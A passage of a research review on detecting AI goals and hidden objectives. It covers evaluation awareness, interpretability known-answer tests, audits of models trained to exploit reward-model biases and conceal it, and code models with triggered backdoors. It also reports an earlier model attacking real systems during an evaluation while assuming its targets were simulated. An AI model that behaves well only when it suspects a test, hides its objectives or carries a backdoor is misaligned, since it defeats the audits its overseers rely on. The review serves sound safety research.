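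A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and a model that believes it may still behave as usual. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an attempt by Anthropic, the model's developer, to measure something closer to an effect on behaviour. Reviewers used interpretability tools to examine records of Mythos 5.2 in simulated situations. In 43% of them, the model seemed to treat the situation internally as a test and to let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema finds Anthropic's wording unclear, and objects that the company says little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

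A model that values honesty and one that values appearing honest to its testers can pass the same behavioural tests. Suppose the second model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and misbehaves half the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 of 100 trials, only the other 4 can expose it, and its chance of behaving well in all 4 is (½)^4, or about 6%. If it suspected a test in only half the trials, its chance of a clean record would be less than one in a hundred trillion. So 100 good results may be no stronger evidence than 4 from trials where the model doesn't suspect a test, and running more tests that raise as much suspicion would add little.

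Wang and colleagues think their results are less vulnerable to this problem because the models had to do the tasks whether or not they suspected a test, and because few of the choices had an obvious right answer. Their argument is convincing for the choice between 20 temperature conversions and 40, but less so for obscene questions or ethical judgements, where a model could easily guess what its developers want.

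It is better to measure the effect directly, by putting a model in pairs of situations that differ only in how much they look like a test. If it behaves the same way in both, its behaviour in tests is a better guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Comparing the runs in which it mentioned a test with those in which it didn't would be less reliable, because the situations that make it suspect a test may also be the most tempting.

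When a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour loses more value as evidence than its bad behaviour does. A model that wants to impress its testers has a reason to behave well, but no similar reason to behave badly. It might cause harm only because it thinks the victims are imaginary, but that explanation can be wrong. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an earlier Claude model that had tried to attack real people's systems during an evaluation. In reconstructions of the incident, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

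## Tests on systems whose goals or workings were known in advance

In a known-answer test, experimenters take a system whose design they already know, or give it a goal themselves, and see whether a method can recover what they know. This avoids a difficulty in studying animals and people, whose values aren't known in advance. Researchers who predicted which odour a fly would prefer could check the prediction only against the fly's own inconsistent choices. Similarly, if people pay less than they said they would, nobody can be sure which figure better reflects what they value.

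### A microprocessor studied like a brain

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the microprocessor that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's games console. To build the simulation, engineers dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the circuits through a microscope and traced the connections. They then simulated the chip's 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches. Jonas and Kording studied the simulated chip while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

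They knew what a good answer would look like, because electrical engineering students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. None of the methods produced anything close to this description.

The chip has only one physical type of transistor, but an algorithm that sorts neurons into types by their connections also sorted the transistors into types, such as those that hold a value and those that reverse a signal. These groups reflected the local wiring. The researchers then disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 each stopped two games, and 186 each stopped only one. The transistors in this last group do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers,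 and a game may have failed because it was the only one that needed a particular operation while starting up. Someone who saw the same result in a brain might wrongly conclude that some of its cells were specialised for Donkey Kong.

Recordings of the transistors' activity were just as misleading. Some transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel, although their function had no direct connection with brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of the chip's arithmetic. While the chip was running Pitfall, however, the test missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity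 of all the transistors to six patterns, some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These were real features of the design, but identifying them doesn't show what the chip is computing.

Even someone who understood the transistors perfectly could not have worked out the aim of any game from them, because the games were programs stored in memory and the same wiring ran all three. An inspector would need the contents of the game cartridge to discover that the player of Space Invaders has to shoot aliens.

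Learning changes a brain's synapses, whereas the chip's games were stored on separate cartridges. A sufficiently detailed map of a brain might therefore contain the equivalent of both the chip and the game, though mixed together. In other respects the chip was easier to study, since it has one kind of component, behaves predictably and allows any experiment. The test was still narrow, because the simulation covered only ten seconds of each game, with nobody playing. The results are a reason for caution about these methods of analysis, but they don't prove that wiring is uninformative. The simulation ran correctly because the engineers had the full wiring and knew how a transistor responds to its inputs.

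Jonas and Kording accept that better theories would have helped. If they had suspected that the chip contained adders, they could have searched for them. A one-bit adder takes two bits and a carry from the previous column, so an experimenter could test a suspected adder on all eight combinations of inputs. For 1, 1 and 0, it should give 0 and carry 1. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) had already argued that neuroscience lacks such theories. In it, a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and learns that the video card is necessary for the picture, but does not learn how a computer works.

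This reply is convincing for mechanisms that somebody has already thought of. Researchers made progress with the fly's visual system, for example, by assuming that it detects motion. But assuming that the chip contains an adder would not help anyone work out which game it was running. That would require a hypothesis about where the system stores its goals.

### Recognising assigned characters from their actions

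Starace and Soule (2026), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, tested how much of an agent's values an observer can recover from its behaviour. They had a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, play characters exploring a text-based dungeon. Each character had one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine moral outlooks from the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, ranging from lawful good to chaotic evil. The researchers call these outlooks belief systems, though they mainly concern what a character thinks is right rather than what it thinks is true.

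The 36 combinations produced over 1.5 million action sequences. Treasure tested the motivations, since a character who wants wealth should take a heavy golden idol, for example, while one who wants speed should leave it. Encounters tested the moral outlooks, such as when an official offered the character a share of corrupt power. The researchers trained classifiers on most of the games and tested them on the rest.

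The classifiers identified the motivation 98 to 100% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They identified the moral outlook at most 34% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Identifying one of four equally common motivations requires 2 bits of information, and the classifier recovered 1.95. Identifying one of nine outlooks requires about 3.17 bits, and the best classifier recovered 0.52.

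Chaotic evil characters were the easiest to recognise, at 59%, and lawful neutral ones the hardest, at 23%. Starace and Soule explain that betrayal has few motives, whereas a character might help a stranger out of compassion, because a rule requires it, or to keep good and evil in balance. More evidence of the same kind did little to separate these motives. When the researchers increased the share of the dungeon filled with tests of moral outlook from 30% to 81%, and also gave the classifier the questions that characters asked, one type of classifier's accuracy rose from 19.2% to 23.0%. An encounter in which the rules forbid helping would be more useful, because compassion and obedience would then lead to different actions.

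The labels may also partly explain the classifier's failure. In one game, a warden offered a chaotic evil character cruel power over prisoners, and the character reported the abuse to the authorities. The scoring system gave this action 0.9 out of 1 for consistency with the character's profile. If evil characters often behaved like this, the classifier may have failed because the model didn't play the part it was assigned. Starace and Soule excluded games with an average score below 0.7, but that filter relied on the same scoring system.

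The classifier's success with motivations also came under favourable conditions. The filter removed characters who wavered, the classifier had only four answers to choose from, and it had been trained on thousands of labelled games played by the same model. When three other language models played the characters, its accuracy fell to between 59% and 64% for motivations and between 11% and 22% for moral outlooks.

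An assigned character resembles a borrowed goal more than a learned value. It comes from a prompt, lasts for one game, and competes with dispositions from the model's training, which may explain the evil character's concern for the prisoners. A learned value could be harder to recognise, because it need not match any label on an observer's list, or easier, because it would affect the agent's behaviour in many more settings. The experiment supports the general point that an agent's goal is easier to see than its reasons for helping others, but the percentages may not apply to learned values.

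### False beliefs and missing goals

An agent that takes a wrong turn may not be pursuing the goal, or it may be mistaken about where the goal is. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to distinguish these explanations. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, the complete maze as input and instructed it to move one step at a time to a goal square. It chose the best available move 97% of the time in 7 by 7 mazes and 79% of the time in 15 by 15 mazes.

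The researchers trained a small network to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations, recorded just before the model began to reason about its move. This decoder identified about 70% of the squares correctly and placed the agent and the goal, on average, less than two squares from their true positions. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the decoded map. If the goal is directly to the agent's right but the map shows it one row higher, for example, moving up is a mistake in the real maze but makes sense on the map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map.

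Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the agent's failures came from inaccurate beliefs rather than a lack of purpose. This may be true, but the 57.9% could be too high, because the decoder also makes mistakes. The agent's moves matched the best moves in the real maze 87% of the time but matched the best moves on the decoded map only 82.5% of the time, so the map was probably not a faithful copy of the agent's beliefs. Even a map with random errors would make some wrong moves look correct, since two of the four directions are often equally good in an open space. A comparison with randomly distorted maps would show how many wrong moves look correct by chance.

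The evidence that the agent used the decoded map is also weak. The researchers replaced some of its activations with those from a maze in which the agent or the goal was in a different place. The agent's moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions in the text where the researchers had decoded the map, had no effect. With the agent in the survival game Craftax, too, being able to decode information had not meant being able to control behaviour.

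Arghal and colleagues also tried to decode the agent's next ten moves from its activations. The decoder predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time using activations recorded before the agent reasoned, and 66% using those recorded afterwards. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly at most 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The activations therefore contained some information about a plan, but mostly about the next step.

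Simple behavioural tests showed that the agent tended to go for keys, though nobody had given it that goal. When Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in mazes without a door, the agent collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards it. In other mazes with two equally short routes, one of them past a useless key, the agent picked up the key 67% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. So even when experimenters know which goal they gave an agent, they may not know what else it is drawn to, much as the mouse trained to find cheese also headed for the corner.

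### Audits of planted behaviour

An auditor usually has no list of candidate goals, and the model may not admit to the right one. Samuel Marks and colleagues set up such a case in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit the biases of a reward model, a second network that companies often use to score a language model's answers during training. They also trained it to conceal this objective, then challenged four teams to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams succeeded.

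People can't retake a test once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues built one for automated auditors. They trained 14 behaviours into copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each in four ways, and also trained the 56 models not to confess. Some of the behaviours resemble values, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests or withholding information from users who might harm animals. Others are habits, such as becoming more peppy as a conversation goes on.

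The auditor, a fairly small language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, could talk to the model under investigation and, in most trials, use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, only conversation | 35.5% |
| Varied passages of text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Varied prompts for the model to write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
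| Varied opening words that the model's answer must begin with | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from a separate automated tester | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's activations intended to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Five of the 13 set-ups gave the auditor a tool that read or changed activations, and none gave it a tool that read the weights without running the model. On one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, the five activation tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on a similar group that had learned from example conversations. On the hardest models, no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

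Internal access helped most when it suggested a topic that the auditor could ask about. With conversation alone, the auditor identified one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features, showed features related to regulation and criticism of governments. With this lead, the auditor succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts. In a model that cheats on programming tests, the tool showed features about the format of programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions and missed the cheating.

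The success rates therefore depend on the auditor's skill and on what a tool reveals. A stronger auditing model might make better use of the same activations, so the rates don't show that a model's activations contain less information about its goals than conversation does.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a more successful use of activity. The researchers gave each of two models three odd objectives: promoting a fictional dessert, defending ancient astronomy and praising the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They then looked for activity that the features of a panel of reference models could not explain. The features they found were 5 to 22 times as active when a model pursued its objective as they were in control text. Suppressing these features reduced the planted behaviour from 100% to 0%. However, the researchers found the features in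 transcripts where the objective was already visible. They therefore showed that they could locate and block a known objective, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

### Reading weights compared with asking questions

A few experiments compare what an auditor can learn from a model's weights with what it can learn by running the model. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* used models that write code. A secret phrase in the prompt made each backdoored model send web requests to the wrong address. A language model given a summary of the changed weights found 40 of 47 such backdoors and raised 7 false alarms on 320 clean updates. A simple script that searched the same summary for suspicious words did about as well.

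The same reviewer found 46 of the 47 with a test that ran each model on only six ordinary tasks and listed the words that the training update had made more likely. The test worked without the secret phrase because the update had slightly raised the probability of the wrong address even when the model would not have written it. The difference between 40 and 46 could be due to chance, but examining the weights had no clear advantage here, even for behaviour with a hidden trigger.

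The reviewer's verdict also depended on the purpose of the update, which could not be read from the weights even though they could show what had changed. When the instructions said that the change of address was intended, the reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47.

Liu and Yang (2026) made a similar comparison in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, using models that predict how stroke patients will fare. These models don't have goals, but the researchers had planted faults in them, such as underestimating the risk for one group of patients. GPT-6 Astra could only submit made-up patients and see the predictions, yet it found the fault in 69 of 72 runs. It also reported many problems that were minor or absent, and 60% of those the researchers could check failed the check.

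Liu and Yang also gave the auditor the weights of two neural networks without planted faults. With the weights, the auditor's simplified description accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions, compared with 94.7% from queries alone. The networks had only 25 inputs, so a few well-chosen queries could cover most of their behaviour. Nobody could explore a language model that thoroughly, so weights might add more there.

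Attempts to describe networks in words directly from their weights have so far been unreliable. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) gave a language model the raw weights of small image-recognition networks and asked it what they recognised. The model recovered some real structure and did local arithmetic accurately, but it based several claims on tracing only part of a network, and those claims failed the researchers' checks.

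Chen, Lin and Shao (2026), in *Imprint Reader*, trained a language model to describe changes in weights. They added each change to the model's own weights and asked it what was new. On changes it had not seen before, the model correctly described 16% of planted behaviours and 2% of planted facts in at least one of 100 attempts. An auditor who didn't already know the answer would have to work out which of the 100 descriptions was right.

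### Reports of trained preferences

The simplest method is to ask an agent what it wants, and the answer can be checked if the agent was trained to have a known tendency. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of either risky or cautious choices. The examples never described the tendency, but *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models could later describe it with significant accuracy.

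Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models could also report how much they cared about each feature of a choice. They made up 100 characters, each facing a different kind of decision, with a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five features. Suppose Macbeth is buying a flat and gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and a walkable neighbourhood a weight of −40. If one flat scores 0.5 and 0.2 on these features, its total is 0.5 × 80 − 0.2 × 40 = 32. Another that scores 0.9 and 0.8 gets 72 − 32 = 40, so Macbeth prefers the second.

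The researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the preference weights. They then used thousands of new choices by the models to estimate the weights each model had learned, and asked the models to report those weights in separate conversations. The correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Before this training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense could not explain the higher correlations afterwards.

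Training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlation for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. The best result for people in a comparable task is about 0.80. Reports about preferences the researchers had not planted also improved, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o. But these too were preferences the model attributed to characters, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would choose, so accurate reports of them are weaker evidence that a model can describe its own values.

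Plunkett and colleagues don't know whether the models inspected anything inside themselves. Learning to choose in a certain way may simply have taught the models to describe themselves that way. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about its own training. The models became better at predicting their behaviour, but there was no clear evidence that they had privileged access to the causes of that behaviour. The paper also reports simple failures. In one, two models said that an edit to a prompt would not change the answer, but the answer changed from 623 to 622.

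Models' reports about themselves can still change with their behaviour. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) studied models that had become broadly harmful after narrow training. The models described themselves as more harmful after this training, and as less harmful once further training had made them safer. The effect was clear in models trained on trivia but weak and inconsistent in models trained on code.

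None of these models had been trained to hide the preference in question. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to get accurate reports from models that had been. Goel and colleagues had developed an adapter that makes a model describe how training has changed it, and Shenoy, Yang and colleagues extended this method to larger models and more varied behaviours. With their adapter attached to the *AuditBench* models, the auditor succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in their tests. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best conversation tool, so the real advantage may be smaller.

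The method worked less well for behaviour that the original model already had. For two planted behaviours, 22% and 26% of answers described the behaviour correctly when it was new, but 8% and 10% did when it was present from the start. This seriously limits the method's use for finding values that a model acquired early in its training.

Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on a copy of Marks's model with the hidden objective. The model's answers to 100 general questions revealed 16 of its 52 planted behaviours, compared with 2 without the adapter. But none of the answers stated the objective behind all of these behaviours, which was to get high scores from the reward model. An auditor might guess the objective from the 16 revealed behaviours, but would still be inferring it from behaviour.

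### The tests compared

| System | Known answer | Access used | Result | What was missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessor (Jonas and Kording) | The chip's full design | Wiring, activity and damage to single transistors | Clock, memory signal and some influences between parts | How the chip computes, and the games in its memory |
| Dungeon characters (Starace and Soule) | Motivation and moral outlook | Actions and, in later games, questions | 98–100% of motivations, at most 34% of outlooks | The reasons behind helpful acts |
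| Maze agent (Arghal and colleagues) | The goal square | Moves and activity | 57.9% of wrong moves were right on the decoded map | Whether the agent used that map |
| 56 language models (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 14 planted behaviours | Conversation, with or without activity | 35.5% with conversation alone, 58.0% with the best tool | Some behaviours for which the tools had shown good leads |
| Code-writing models (*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*) | A planted backdoor | Weights or outputs | 40 of 47 from weights, 46 of 47 from outputs | All 48 backdoors in adapters, when the reviewer had only the weights |
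| Stroke models (Liu and Yang) | A planted fault | Queries | Found in 69 of 72 runs | Which reported problems were real, without further checks |
| Changes in weights (Chen and colleagues) | Planted facts and behaviours | Weights added to a trained reader | 2% of facts and 16% of behaviours in 100 attempts | Most of what the models had learned |
| Models making choices for characters (Plunkett and colleagues) | Random preference weights | Self-report | Correlation of about 0.5, or 0.75 after training | Whether the models inspected themselves |
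| Copy of Marks's model (Shenoy and colleagues) | 52 behaviours and the objective behind them | Self-report with added weights | 16 behaviours | The objective |
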